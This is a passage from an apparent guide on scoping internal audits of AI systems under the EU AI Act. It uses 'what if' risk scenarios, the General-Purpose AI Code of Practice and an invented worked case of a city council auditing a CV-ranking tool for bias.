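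Until they do, they can use ranges. If the three guessed percentages are 50–95%, 30–70% and 50–100%, the answer is between about 0.4 and 3.3 pupils a year. This range is wide, but even its lower end justifies releasing the results earlier.

When data are scarce, Touzet and colleagues recommend using a formal procedure to collect estimates from a varied panel of experts who have practised estimating probabilities. A computer can then draw thousands of values from the experts' ranges to show how the uncertainties combine, and the assessor can update the result as evidence comes in. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

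The reply is convincing for the exam program, because the school and the company can soon replace most of the guesses with counts. It is weaker for unprecedented events, such as humans losing control of an advanced model, because even careful experts have little to check their estimates against. Assessors may still be able to use the chain to find where a safeguard could break it, but a low final estimate would be a poor reason to accept the risk.

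### Scenarios in the code of practice

Scenarios already have a formal role in the rules for the most advanced AI models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

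The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to identify the systemic risks of their model and write "appropriate" scenarios for each. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then build on the scenarios to model how each risk could arise, and estimate its probability and severity in words or numbers.

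The code defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This definition gives a provider almost no help in writing one. The code requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be appropriate, but it doesn't list what a scenario should contain.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific about serious incidents that have already happened than about scenarios of future harm. Signatories must report the harm, the victims or affected group, the chain of events, the model's part in it and their own response, and they must analyse the root cause. A provider could use the same headings for its scenarios. For a cyberattack, for example, it would have to identify the likely victims in advance, and it could later compare a real incident with what it had expected.

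The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for "systemic risk assurance", which means assuring the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body, that the company's risk processes and measures are adequate. A company can meet this requirement by giving the job to someone such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, as appropriate, outside reviewers. Smaller companies may instead have their supervisory body carry out periodic assessments.

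The code describes the internal checks only as "appropriate" and doesn't expressly require anyone to read the scenarios. But the auditor has to judge whether the company's processes are adequate, and writing scenarios is one of them. An auditor who only confirmed that the scenarios existed could miss that they all considered only the company's own servers and included no victims outside the company.

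## Internal audit and how its scope is set

By the time an auditor arrives, the exam-scoring company may have a risk register, the log of a "what if" session and a folder of scenarios. The auditor won't have time to check everything. The audit scope states which systems, questions, periods and evidence the audit covers. If the scope is badly chosen, even careful work can be useless. For example, if an audit covers only the program's server security, a school can't learn from it how the program marks pupils who write in their second language.

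### Three checks that companies call internal

| Check | Who carries it out | What they ask | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment by "internal control" (Annex VI) | The provider | Does this system meet the Act's requirements? | Yes, for most uses listed in Annex III |
| Audit of a management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Impartial staff or contractors | Does the organisation follow the standard and its own procedures? | No |
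| Audit by an internal audit function | A department that reports to the board | Do the organisation's controls keep its risks down? | No, though EU financial law requires banks and insurers to have such a function |

Under Annex VI, the exam-scoring company assesses its own product. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. The lead developer could do all of this, because Annex VI doesn't require the assessor to be independent. The procedure's name, "internal control", is confusing because auditors use "control" for any measure that reduces a risk, such as having a teacher re-mark failed papers.

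Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, contrast this with Annex VII, under which a notified body (an authorised outside assessor) examines the provider's evidence. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, slides for a webinar by BSI, a certification company that sells assessments, say that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo a third-party assessment. That is wrong for the exam scorer's provider and for the school.

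ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, requires regular internal audits by objective, impartial auditors. Following it is voluntary and brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. EN 18286, the European standard that the Commission harmonised in October 2026, is also voluntary, although providers of high-risk systems must have the quality management system it describes. Naderi and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance about an organisation, while EN 18286 concerns a defined set of AI systems and whether each complies with the Act throughout its life.

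The European standard may not require internal audits. The contents list of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes clauses on review, improvement and planned changes, but none headed "internal audit". A provider that plans to justify an audit budget by citing the harmonised standard should first check the review clause of the published edition.

So a provider can meet the Act's duties without anyone independent examining its exam scorer. The code of practice for the most advanced AI models comes closer to requiring an internal audit function, but treats it as one of several ways to provide assurance.

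### Which systems to audit this year

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, issues the Global Internal Audit Standards. Members must follow them, but they are not law. The IIA's *Engagement Planning* (2026) explains how the standards work at two levels. Each year, the audit function assesses risks across the organisation and draws up a plan of audits. For each planned audit, it then assesses risks more narrowly and decides what to examine.

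Raji and colleagues do not explain how to choose which systems to audit each year, which is a large gap for a university with forty AI tools and two auditors. Their method is for organisations that have already decided to audit a system, and they say that this decision depends on the industry, the case and the audit team's resources.

The obvious first step is to list those tools. *The AI Act* (2025), a guide from the European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing (ECIIA), recommends a registry of every AI system a company uses or sells that records each system's class under the Act. It warns that the classes are legal definitions, not a traditional risk analysis. A university that audited strictly by class would examine its exam scorer every year but never check its mail filter, even though the filter might be losing offer letters.

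MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* advises auditing each of an organisation's uses of AI separately, starting where the stakes are highest. Listing uses instead of products matters for general-purpose tools. If a university uses one assistant to draft its newsletter and to grade essays, those are two entries on the audit list, and only the grading warrants an early audit.

"What if" questions can help here without a full session for each tool. Someone who knows the tool and someone who knows the people it affects could spend an hour discussing the worst thing the tool could plausibly do and who would notice. I would give the second question nearly as much weight as the first. Students will complain within minutes if the timetable software puts two lectures in one room, but an applicant who never receives an offer letter assumes there was no offer.

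According to the IIA, however, an assurance audit focuses on risks that could prevent an activity from achieving its business objectives. A sample matrix in its guide rates foreign exchange and malware as high risks. If the program wrongly fails a pupil, the company may lose nothing, particularly if the pupil believes the mark. Auditors also examine compliance with laws, so harm to pupils can enter the plan as a legal risk, but only where a law covers the system. A head of audit who wants to catch the other cases should rate harm to people separately from harm to the organisation, and let either rating be enough to put a system in the plan.

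### What to examine within one audit

Once an audit is in the plan, the auditors study the activity, assess its risks and set objectives. For the exam-scoring company, one objective might be to check whether the company finds and corrects wrong fails before pupils lose a university place. The scope must then be broad enough to meet the objective. According to the IIA, a scope may define processes, locations, business units, systems and time periods. In this example, the scope would have to include the schools' appeals as well as the scoring model, so the company needs a contract that lets it ask schools for their records.

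The auditors also need criteria, the standards against which they judge what they find. If management or the board has already set adequate criteria, the auditors must use them. An average error rate may be inadequate as the only criterion, because the program could meet it while doing far worse for second-language pupils. Laws also count as criteria, and Article 9 requires the provider to test against thresholds suited to the system's purpose, so the auditors have good grounds to ask for a separate threshold for these pupils.

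The guide urges auditors to state what they have left out and why, but says the Standards do not require this. The Standards should require it for AI systems, because a reader who finds no mention of appeals in an audit report can't tell whether the auditors found the appeals satisfactory or never looked at them.

Who asked for an exclusion also matters. If the product manager wants appeals left out because "the schools handle those", the auditors should consider whether it is a scope limitation, a restriction that could stop them from meeting their objectives. They must discuss a limitation with management and may need to take it to the board. The chief audit executive approves the scope before the work begins and any later change to it.

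These safeguards apply to assurance engagements, where the auditors mainly decide the objectives and scope, whereas the client normally decides them in an advisory engagement. A product manager can therefore get a more favorable scope by asking the audit department for advice, and colleagues may later mistake the result for an audit.

### The five stages of an algorithmic audit

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit of an AI system into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit takes place before launch, while the company can still abandon the product. Because the auditors are employees, they can examine training data and unfinished versions of the model, which outsiders rarely see.

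The paper describes a fictional consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to tools that real authorities have used. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a smile detector that triggers the cameras in its photo booths. The consultancy audits both products against five principles it has adopted, including privacy, safety and non-discrimination.

For the scoping stage, the product team supplies a requirements document or project proposal and confirms which ethical objectives and principles apply. The auditors review why the client wants the product and what effect it should have. They map the intended uses and look for similar products within the company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries. They use the system as little as possible at this point. The "what if" questions that the paper recommends fit naturally here because the aim is to anticipate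 where harm could come from.

The auditors produce two documents from this. The first is an ethical review, which covers who the product is likely to affect and how, and whether it fits the company's principles. An internal review board with varied members, modelled on the boards that protect participants in medical research, examines the proposal and records its views. The second is a social impact assessment, which informs the review. It covers changes, good and bad, to people's ways of life, culture, community, political systems, environment, health, rights and experiences. It also rates the severity of a harm by how far the setting could amplify it. For example, a rate of missed cases that is a nuisance in a photo booth may be fatal in child protection.

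At this stage, the auditors expect little more from the booth than inconvenience, excluded customers and dissatisfaction. For the screening tool, they already foresee deaths and separated families. The remaining stages develop both cases:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Photo booth | Child-abuse screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, review earlier versions, begin an FMEA | The detector fails people who smile differently, including some autistic people | A false alarm may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child dead |
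| Artifact collection | Check that the documents on the data, model and design exist | About 22% of the faces in the training data are of people over 46 | No example |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that the FMEA ranked highest | Images designed to confuse the detector | Varied profiles, altered to reveal bias by race or social class |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on remedies | Train on more varied faces, let customers opt in, then launch | Perhaps stop the project |

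In the booth case, the auditors treated exclusion as a minor matter of customer satisfaction during scoping, but by the next stage, mapping, they saw it as a pattern of failure affecting particular groups. If they had fixed the scope on the first day, they might have spent the audit on camera faults. Auditors should therefore expect to reopen the scope after mapping, using the IIA's procedure for approving and recording changes.

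In the testing stage, the auditors rate each risk by severity and likelihood, and they estimate likelihood partly from how often the system fails in adversarial tests. This step needs correcting, because a tester who chooses difficult images will see far more failures than would occur at a booth in a shopping centre. If the detector misses 30 of 100 images picked to confuse it, the failure is possible and perhaps easy to provoke. To estimate how often customers will encounter it, the auditors need a sample of ordinary customers, with enough people from each group that matters.

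### From an answer to a line of scope

The paper doesn't explain how an answer to a "what if" question becomes something an auditor examines. The example of the city's benefits chatbot can illustrate the missing steps. Suppose the chatbot has been running for six months, the log from the "what if" session still lists the original safeguards, and the city's internal auditors have twelve days for the audit.

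Internal auditors first rank the answers to the "what if" questions by severity, and by probability where the severity is equal. For each answer, they identify the control meant to prevent the harm. Then they decide what evidence would show whether the control works, and how long it would take to collect.

| What if... | Severity and probability | Control | Evidence | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
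| a violent husband reads the chat on a shared tablet? | Very high, unlikely | Session ends after 30 minutes | Attempts to recover a closed chat on the libraries' tablets | 2 |
| a resident takes "you may not qualify" for a refusal? | High, likely | Disclaimer | A trial in which claimants read such answers and explain what they would do next | 5 |
| the chatbot quotes last year's income limit? | Medium, likely | Yearly review of sources | Dates of recent rule changes, compared with the dates on which the answers changed | 4 |
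| a resident means a business partner by "partner"? | Medium, possible | None | A few test conversations to confirm the gap | 1 |
| the model's host is offline on the last day for heating grants? | Medium, unlikely | Phone line until 5 p.m. | Call records from past deadlines and a simulated outage | 4 |

The first four rows use up the twelve days, so the audit leaves out the outage. The reason to record is the true one: the work needs four days, and the auditors judged the other harms more severe or more probable. "Not applicable" or "low risk" would mislead whoever plans next year's audit. The line for the tablet might read:

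> The audit covers traces of chatbot conversations on the tablets in the city's libraries, tested on the version now in use. It excludes residents' own devices, because the city can't change their settings, but it does cover the chatbot's advice on deleting a conversation from those devices.

Once the control is named, auditors should ask, before any testing, whether it would prevent the harm if it worked perfectly. The IIA expects controls to be well designed as well as operating. The 30-minute limit fails on design because a husband could pick up the tablet after five minutes. The auditors can report this on the first morning and use their two days to find out how much of the conversation he could read.

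The disclaimer needs a different kind of evidence. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests of how a system behaves, and they treat the two as complementary. An auditor can confirm in ten minutes that a disclaimer appears under every answer, but finding out whether residents understand it requires testing, so that row takes five days.

The same paper shows how easily auditors can settle for the quicker kind of evidence. It lists seven ways to verify human agency and oversight, such as confirming that a person can override the system, and classifies all seven as controls. An auditor who used only this list could confirm that teachers can change the exam scorer's marks without learning whether they notice the wrong ones. To test that directly, the auditor could give a few teachers a batch of exam papers with known scoring errors.

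### Starting from people or from topics

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil uses a table called the Ethical Matrix, which she adapted from the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and each column is a concern, such as privacy or wrong results. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the wider approach as identifying how the system could fail and hurt people, then working out how to monitor for those failures. Affected communities and subject experts take part in the discussion, which avoids technical language.

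For the chatbot, the rows might include carers, people living with a violent partner, and call-centre staff. The rows make gaps visible, which a "what if" log does not, because a log contains only the events that people thought of. If nobody has thought of anything that could go wrong for call-centre staff, their row is empty and someone may ask why. But an entry such as "carers: wrong information" is too vague to test until someone turns it into an event like the outdated income limit.

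*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, sets an audit's scope by topic. Auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm said in interviews that they pieced together questions from many frameworks and struggled to tell which were relevant. Sewandono combined fourteen frameworks into one set of questions, then adapted a method from corporate sustainability reporting to narrow it. In such reporting, a company asks its stakeholders which topics are material, meaning important enough to report on. In an AI audit, stakeholders rank the topics, and their ranking determines which questions the auditors ask.

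Public Eye is the city of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system. A mock audit from the perspective of the people it monitors produced a list of questions about privacy, transparency and fairness. These are reasonable concerns for someone walking past a camera, but the selected themes did not include technical reliability. If officials relied on the counts to keep a square from becoming dangerously full, an undercount could get people crushed. People tend to prioritise the aspects of a system they can see, as the chatbot survey by Li and colleagues also suggests.

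The three approaches make up for some of each other's weaknesses. I would draw up the matrix first, to settle whose harm counts, and then ask "what if" questions about every row. A materiality ranking is most useful after that, when there are too many harms to examine in the available days and affected people can say which of two equally severe harms they would rather have examined. A potentially fatal harm should stay on the list even if few people mentioned it.

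### Should the answers set the scope?

The argument for letting answers to "what if" questions guide an audit's scope is fairly strong. Auditors have limited time, and the harms most worth checking are severe ones whose prevention depends on a doubtful control. Answers to "what if" questions describe such harms in a testable form. The usual alternative, going through the legal requirements one by one, gives every document similar attention. An auditor could spend a week confirming that the exam-scoring system's technical file is complete and never consider late appeals.

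However, the list comes from the team under audit, so the audit's scope leaves out any harm the team missed. In the London warfarin study, the SWIFT group missed an estimated two thirds of the risks. An audit limited to that group's list could have found every control working, and the service's managers would then have had more confidence in an incomplete list. A team has probably also built no safeguards against the harms it overlooks.

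A second weakness is that if every harm a team names is added to next year's audit, a team that wants a lighter audit will name fewer. A product manager can shorten the list without lying, by saying "let's be realistic" a little earlier in the session.

To address gaps in the team's log of possible harms, auditors can write their own list before they read the log, using complaints, past incidents, similar products and conversations with affected people. If they list 20 serious harms and the log contains only eight of them, the log is a poor basis for the scope, and its weakness is an audit finding. Auditors can also reserve perhaps a fifth of their time for material that nobody has selected, such as 100 random conversations. Every audit should cover some subjects regardless of which harms people imagined, including the quality of the data, the logs and the handling of complaints.

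To address the incentive problem, the audit department can announce that it will treat a serious, foreseeable harm missing from the list as a worse finding than a listed harm with a weak control. This gives teams a reason to list the harms they foresee. It also helps to let teams fix a problem they have reported themselves before the auditors test it.

A third difficulty arises if the auditors lead the session, because they choose the prompts, decide when to move on and influence what goes into the log. When they later judge whether the company identified its risks properly, they are reviewing their own work. The framework of Raji and colleagues creates this risk at several points. The auditors write the ethical review and the social impact assessment, may write missing documentation, and help draw up the plan to reduce the risks. Much of this work is risk assessment, and even if it is useful,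 somebody else needs to audit it.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and advise them to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's. This advice is weak protection on its own. The Global Internal Audit Standards go further by presuming that auditors lack objectivity if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the internal audit function has advised on something it later audits, the chief audit executive has to assign people in a way that protects objectivity.

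Someone from the risk department or an outside facilitator should lead the session. An auditor can sit in, ask questions and note what the leader cut short. If only an auditor has the skill to lead, a different auditor should examine the result, and an audit department with only one AI specialist will have to hire someone to do that. Auditors should not be excluded from the session, because they often know about failures elsewhere in the organisation that the product team has never heard of.

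With these precautions, auditors should use the answers to decide which harms to put first and which controls to test, but not to set the outer limit of the audit.

### Staff, skills and false assurance

ECIIA surveyed internal auditors at more than 40 private companies between July and October 2024. Of their audit functions, 70% had fewer than ten full-time staff and 48% had no auditor who specialised in IT. Most respondents rated their understanding of AI (85%) and of auditing AI (71%) as good or fair, but 56% reported a low understanding of the AI Act. To gain the skills to audit AI, 57% relied on training, 29% on sharing knowledge and only 14% on hiring.

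The sample is small, so the percentages are imprecise. Even if the companies were selected at random, which seems unlikely, a figure of 48% from about 40 answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from roughly a third to nearly two thirds. Financial companies made up 39% of the sample, and since banks and insurers must have an internal audit function, other companies may be worse prepared. The answers are also two years old, and the auditors rated themselves. Still, a department of six people without an IT specialist can't easily supply one auditor to observe a "what if" session and another to test the chatbot. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, which at least gives such departments time to train or hire somebody.

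A superficial audit can be worse than none if other people rely on it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, argue that AI audits are so poorly defined that outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has passed one, and that such claims may worsen bias and harm. A school that reads "audited for fairness" in the exam-scoring company's brochure may decide it doesn't need a teacher to re-mark failed papers. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, adds that people use "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so the audit mentioned in the brochure may have been only a short discussion.

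Companies sometimes seek audits for reasons other than finding faults. The auditors Sewandono interviewed reported that clients sought assurance mainly to manage their reputation and relations with stakeholders. These auditors all worked for one firm that audits other companies, but a company's sales team can also press its internal audit department to provide assurance for the same reasons.

Certificates can also mislead. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. Naderi and colleagues observe that few requirements apply to a provider without high-risk systems, so if it applies the standard without clear declarations, its certified "quality" is close to an empty statement. The maker of a mail filter could truthfully display such a certificate, and a university could take it as evidence that the filter lets offer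 letters through.

A company that advertises an audit should publish the scope next to the claim, including what the auditors left out and who asked them to leave it out. If the company won't, the school can ask for the scope before signing the contract and check whether it covers second-language pupils and appeals.

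## A worked case: a city buys a tool that ranks job applicants

The city, the tool and all figures about them are invented. A city council advertises 50 vacancies a year, receives 4,000 applications and shortlists 800 people for interview. In early 2028 it considers buying a tool that scores each CV for how well it fits the vacancy. Recruiters would see the applicants ranked by score and choose about 16 per vacancy to interview. The provider first sold this design in January 2028, after the high-risk duties for Annex III systems had begun, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply.

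### Classification and preparation

Annex III lists hiring, and the European Commission's draft guidelines give a nearly identical tool as an example of a high-risk system. That tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and "top 5" lists. The council's tool also profiles applicants, so its provider can't use the Article 6(3) exemption.

As a public body, the council must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It starts the assessment before signing the contract, as ECNL would advise. It also looks the tool up in the EU database, because Article 26 forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system that the provider has not registered.

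The "what if" session brings together two recruiters, an IT specialist, the equality officer, a staff representative and a woman the council turned down for a job last year. Someone from the risk department leads it, and an internal auditor observes.

### Eight questions

The team rates likelihood as the chance that the harm reaches at least one person within a year. "Unlikely" means under 10%, "possible" 10–50%, "likely" 50–90% and "very likely" over 90%. These are the first entries in the council's risk register:

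| What if... | Scenario | Right affected | Severity | Likelihood and basis | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a career gap lowers the score? | A payroll clerk returns after two years of cancer treatment. She ranks 65th of 80 and gets no interview. | Non-discrimination | High | Possible: a US lawsuit alleges this of other tools | None |
| the provider updates the model? | An update halfway through a vacancy lowers women's scores. Women who apply late miss the shortlist. | Non-discrimination | High | Likely: four updates last year | Release notes by email |
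| the tool misreads a foreign diploma? | A Syrian electrician appears as unqualified and stays unemployed. | Non-discrimination | High | Likely: 3 errors in 20 diplomas at the sales demonstration | Recruiters check the diplomas of shortlisted people |
| staff stop reading low-ranked files? | A recruiter with one free afternoon reads the top 20 files. A strong applicant in 45th place stays unread. | Equal treatment | Medium | Very likely: recruiters are short of time | Instruction to read every file |
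| a rejected applicant asks why? | The reply says others "matched better". He never learns that the tool missed his driving licence. | Effective remedy | Medium | Very likely: about 150 requests a year | Standard letter |
| managers reuse the scores for promotions? | A manager passes over a care worker because of a score from four years ago. | Fair working conditions, data protection | Medium | Possible: two managers have asked | Contract limits use to recruitment |
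| somebody leaks the applications? | A neighbour reads about an applicant's depression. | Private life | Medium | Unlikely: a security test found no serious fault | Restricted access |
| applicants use AI to fit their CVs to the advert? | A cleaner who wrote her own CV falls from 15th place to 25th. | Equal treatment | Low | Very likely: already common | Interviews |

Two of the safeguards can't do what the council needs. Recruiters check diplomas only after shortlisting, so they never check the electrician's. Following the instruction to read every file would use up the time the council hopes to save with the tool, since 4,000 files at ten minutes each take about 667 hours a year.

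The "possible" rating for career gaps rests on conflicting evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a large American supplier of recruitment software. The judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out applicants using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this ruling was procedural. The judge decided that the plaintiff was allowed to add the allegation, and nobody has yet proved it.

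Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says the technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that customers keep full control of hiring. Neither point would reassure the council much, because a career gap can stand in for a protected trait, and customers control only the decisions on files they open. ITPro also reports that in 2018 Amazon withdrew a recruitment tool it was testing because the tool filtered out women's CVs.

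*BiasLab* (2026) offers mildly encouraging evidence. It asked ten language models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as candidates without one. Overall, all ten leaned towards yes, although DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B leaned slightly towards no under one of the two wordings. But a model that gives a fair answer to this question can still rank CVs unfairly.

A model update can introduce a bias or remove one, so a fairness test on last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a hiring test of 13 language models. The gap between men and women was +1.92 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and −1.85 for its successor, GPT-4o-mini, so the favoured sex changed. For GPT-5.4-mini the gap was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

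The promotion question exposes a gap in the Act. The Commission's draft treats promotion as a separate listed use and counts a failure to promote as a decision. Under Article 25, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a deployer who puts a system to a high-risk use becomes its provider only if the system was not already high-risk, and this one was. A manager who looks up old scores doesn't modify the software either. So the council could use the tool for promotions, which the provider never assessed, without clearly taking on the provider's duties. It would still depart from the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow, and it would have to inform the affected staff and their representatives beforehand.

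As a result of the session, the council changes the contract to require the provider to give it 30 days' notice of updates, a test copy of each version and the council's own logs. The Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but keeping them only that long would leave an annual audit with records for just half the year. After checking with its data protection officer, the council sets the period at 18 months. Recruiters must also read five randomly chosen low-ranked files per vacancy. The council records an owner and a date for each measure in the risk register.

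The council's one mistake is that it starts using the tool in April 2028 without checking the provider's assurance that the tool ignores career gaps.

### The first year's figures

A year later, the equality officer counts how many applicants had spent at least 12 months out of work and education in the past ten years:

| Applicants | Applied | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 600 | 60 | 10% |
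| Without one | 3,400 | 740 | 21.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

The ratio of the two rates is 10 / 21.8 = 0.46, so applicants with a gap were less than half as likely to be shortlisted as those without one. At the overall rate of 20%, 120 of the 600 applicants with a gap would have been shortlisted, twice the actual number. Chance is not a credible explanation, because if the council had picked its 800 names at random, the number with a gap would almost always have fallen between 100 and 140.

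As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold, but a ratio of 0.46 would be hard to ignore under either system.

However, the figures do not show that the tool marks people down for gaps. The applicants may have applied for different jobs. Suppose the council shortlists 5% of applicants for its popular office posts and 30% for everything else, and treats people with and without gaps identically:

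| Type of post | With a gap: applied, shortlisted | Without a gap: applied, shortlisted | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular office posts | 480, 24 | 1,120, 56 | 5% |
| Other posts | 120, 36 | 2,280, 684 | 30% |
| Total | 600, 60 | 3,400, 740 | |

The totals match the real ones exactly, yet a gap makes no difference for any post. The whole disparity arises because 80% of the people with gaps applied for crowded office posts, compared with 33% of the others. Differences in experience could have a similar effect. The ratio could also be 1 despite a penalty if the applicants with gaps were better qualified.

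The recruiters also influence who is shortlisted after the tool scores the applicants. If they distrust gaps, the ratio could be 0.46 even with a neutral tool. Comparing the tool's top 16 for each vacancy with the final shortlist would separate the tool's effect from the recruiters'.

The 600 are also a mixed group, including parents, people recovering from illness and people who spent a year travelling. A tool could treat the parents fairly and the ill badly, and the council would need health data to find out. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article covers deployers because their actions can also cause bias (recital 9).

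The council should therefore begin with invented CVs, which involve no real person's illness. Testers copy a CV and change the dates to remove the gap, keeping the jobs, skills and total years of work the same. If the copy scores higher, the gap itself lowers the score.

### The scope of a 30-day audit

The internal auditors now have 30 working days. They write their own list of harms before reading the team's, then rank the entries by severity and likelihood. Based on the new figures, they raise the likelihood of the career gap entry from "possible" to "likely".

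| In the audit | Evidence | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Career gaps | Shortlisting rates for each type of post, the tool's top 16 compared with the final shortlists, and 200 pairs of CVs with and without the gap | 7 |
| Model updates | Scores for a fixed set of 300 CVs under each version used during the year | 4 |
| Foreign diplomas | The tool's reading of 60 diplomas, compared with the official recognition | 3 |
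| Unread files | Logs of which files recruiters opened, and a second reading of 80 low-ranked files by recruiters who can't see the scores | 4 |
| Requests for reasons | 40 replies, compared with the files and scores | 2 |
| Material nobody selected | 100 random applications and every complaint | 6 |
| Reporting | | 4 |

The auditors decide in advance that the tool passes the career gap test if removing the gap moves at most 4 of the 200 CVs across the shortlisting line. They score each CV twice because some models give the same text slightly different scores, which can move a CV across the line even when its gap hasn't changed.

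The auditors judge replies to requests for reasons against Article 86. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the main elements of that decision, so a reply such as "Others matched better" would fail.

The scope statement reads:

> This audit covers every version of the ranking tool used between 1 April 2028 and 31 March 2029, and the recruiters' use of it for all 50 vacancies advertised in that period. It examines career gaps, model updates, foreign diplomas, unread files, replies to rejected applicants, and a random sample of applications. It excludes promotions because, according to access records, no manager outside recruitment has opened the scores. The council must assess any use of the scores in promotions before it starts. The audit also excludes data security, which an outside firm tested in March 2029,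 and CVs written with AI, because that work would take five days and we judged the other harms more severe. Finally, it excludes the provider's training data because the contract gives us no access to it. This last exclusion limits what we can conclude about causes, and we have reported it to the audit committee.

### Starting from the provider's risk list

The auditors could have avoided the ranking by using the provider's own list of five risks: the service goes offline, attackers copy applicants' data, a file won't open, the scores disagree with recruiters' past choices, and shortlisting rates differ between men and women across all customers.

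These are sensible entries, and testing them could easily fill 30 days. The provider also has data from many employers, so it can detect a small difference between men and women that one council would miss. But of the council's eight questions, only the one about leaked data appears on the list. The provider can't see unread files, poor explanations or promotions in the council's offices.

The fourth entry could itself cause harm. It measures accuracy by agreement with recruiters' past choices, so if those recruiters disliked career gaps, a tool that ranked applicants with gaps lower would do well on the test.

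The provider's test results may also be unavailable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe how plaintiffs suing Workday tried to obtain its bias-testing data. The court refused their request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the company had run the tests to get legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but that did not oblige it to disclose the results. The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. The court found that Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

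This is American litigation, and a European authority would have different powers. But the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work advises companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results confidential. A council that wants to see the results should therefore write that into the contract.

### The harm nobody asked about

The city's main library helps people without a computer apply for jobs. Its volunteers use a CV template with two columns, jobs on the left and dates and certificates on the right. The tool reads straight across both columns, so it joins "forklift driver" to "first aid, 2019" and garbles half the work history. About 120 of the 4,000 applications use this template. Most of these applications come from older or poorer people, and nearly all rank near the bottom.

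None of the eight questions covers this, because everyone at the session assumed that the tool would read the same CV a person would. The provider's list comes closer, with an entry on files that won't open, but these files open without an error message, so the provider's count of failures stays at zero. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) provides evidence of the general problem, reporting that language models screening CVs can react to changes in presentation that leave the applicant's competence the same.

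Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain, since each sees only one rejection. But in May 2029 a library volunteer writes to the council that she has helped 30 people apply and none has had an interview. At the overall rate of 20%, about six of them should have been shortlisted, and the probability of none is 0.8^30, or roughly 1 in 800. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because people write letters about unlucky streaks and not about ordinary ones, and her 30 applicants may have had less experience than most. Even so, her letter is more than enough reason to open the files.

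The audit could have found the fault without her. If 3% of applications use the template, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But the auditor has to compare each CV with the text the tool extracted from it, because the original CV and the score alone don't reveal the fault. If recruiters had made the same comparison for the five low-ranked files they read for each vacancy, they would probably have caught the problem within months.

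If the council has reason to think that normal use of the tool endangers people's fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend that use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It should also update its FRIA, which does not mention people who apply through the library.

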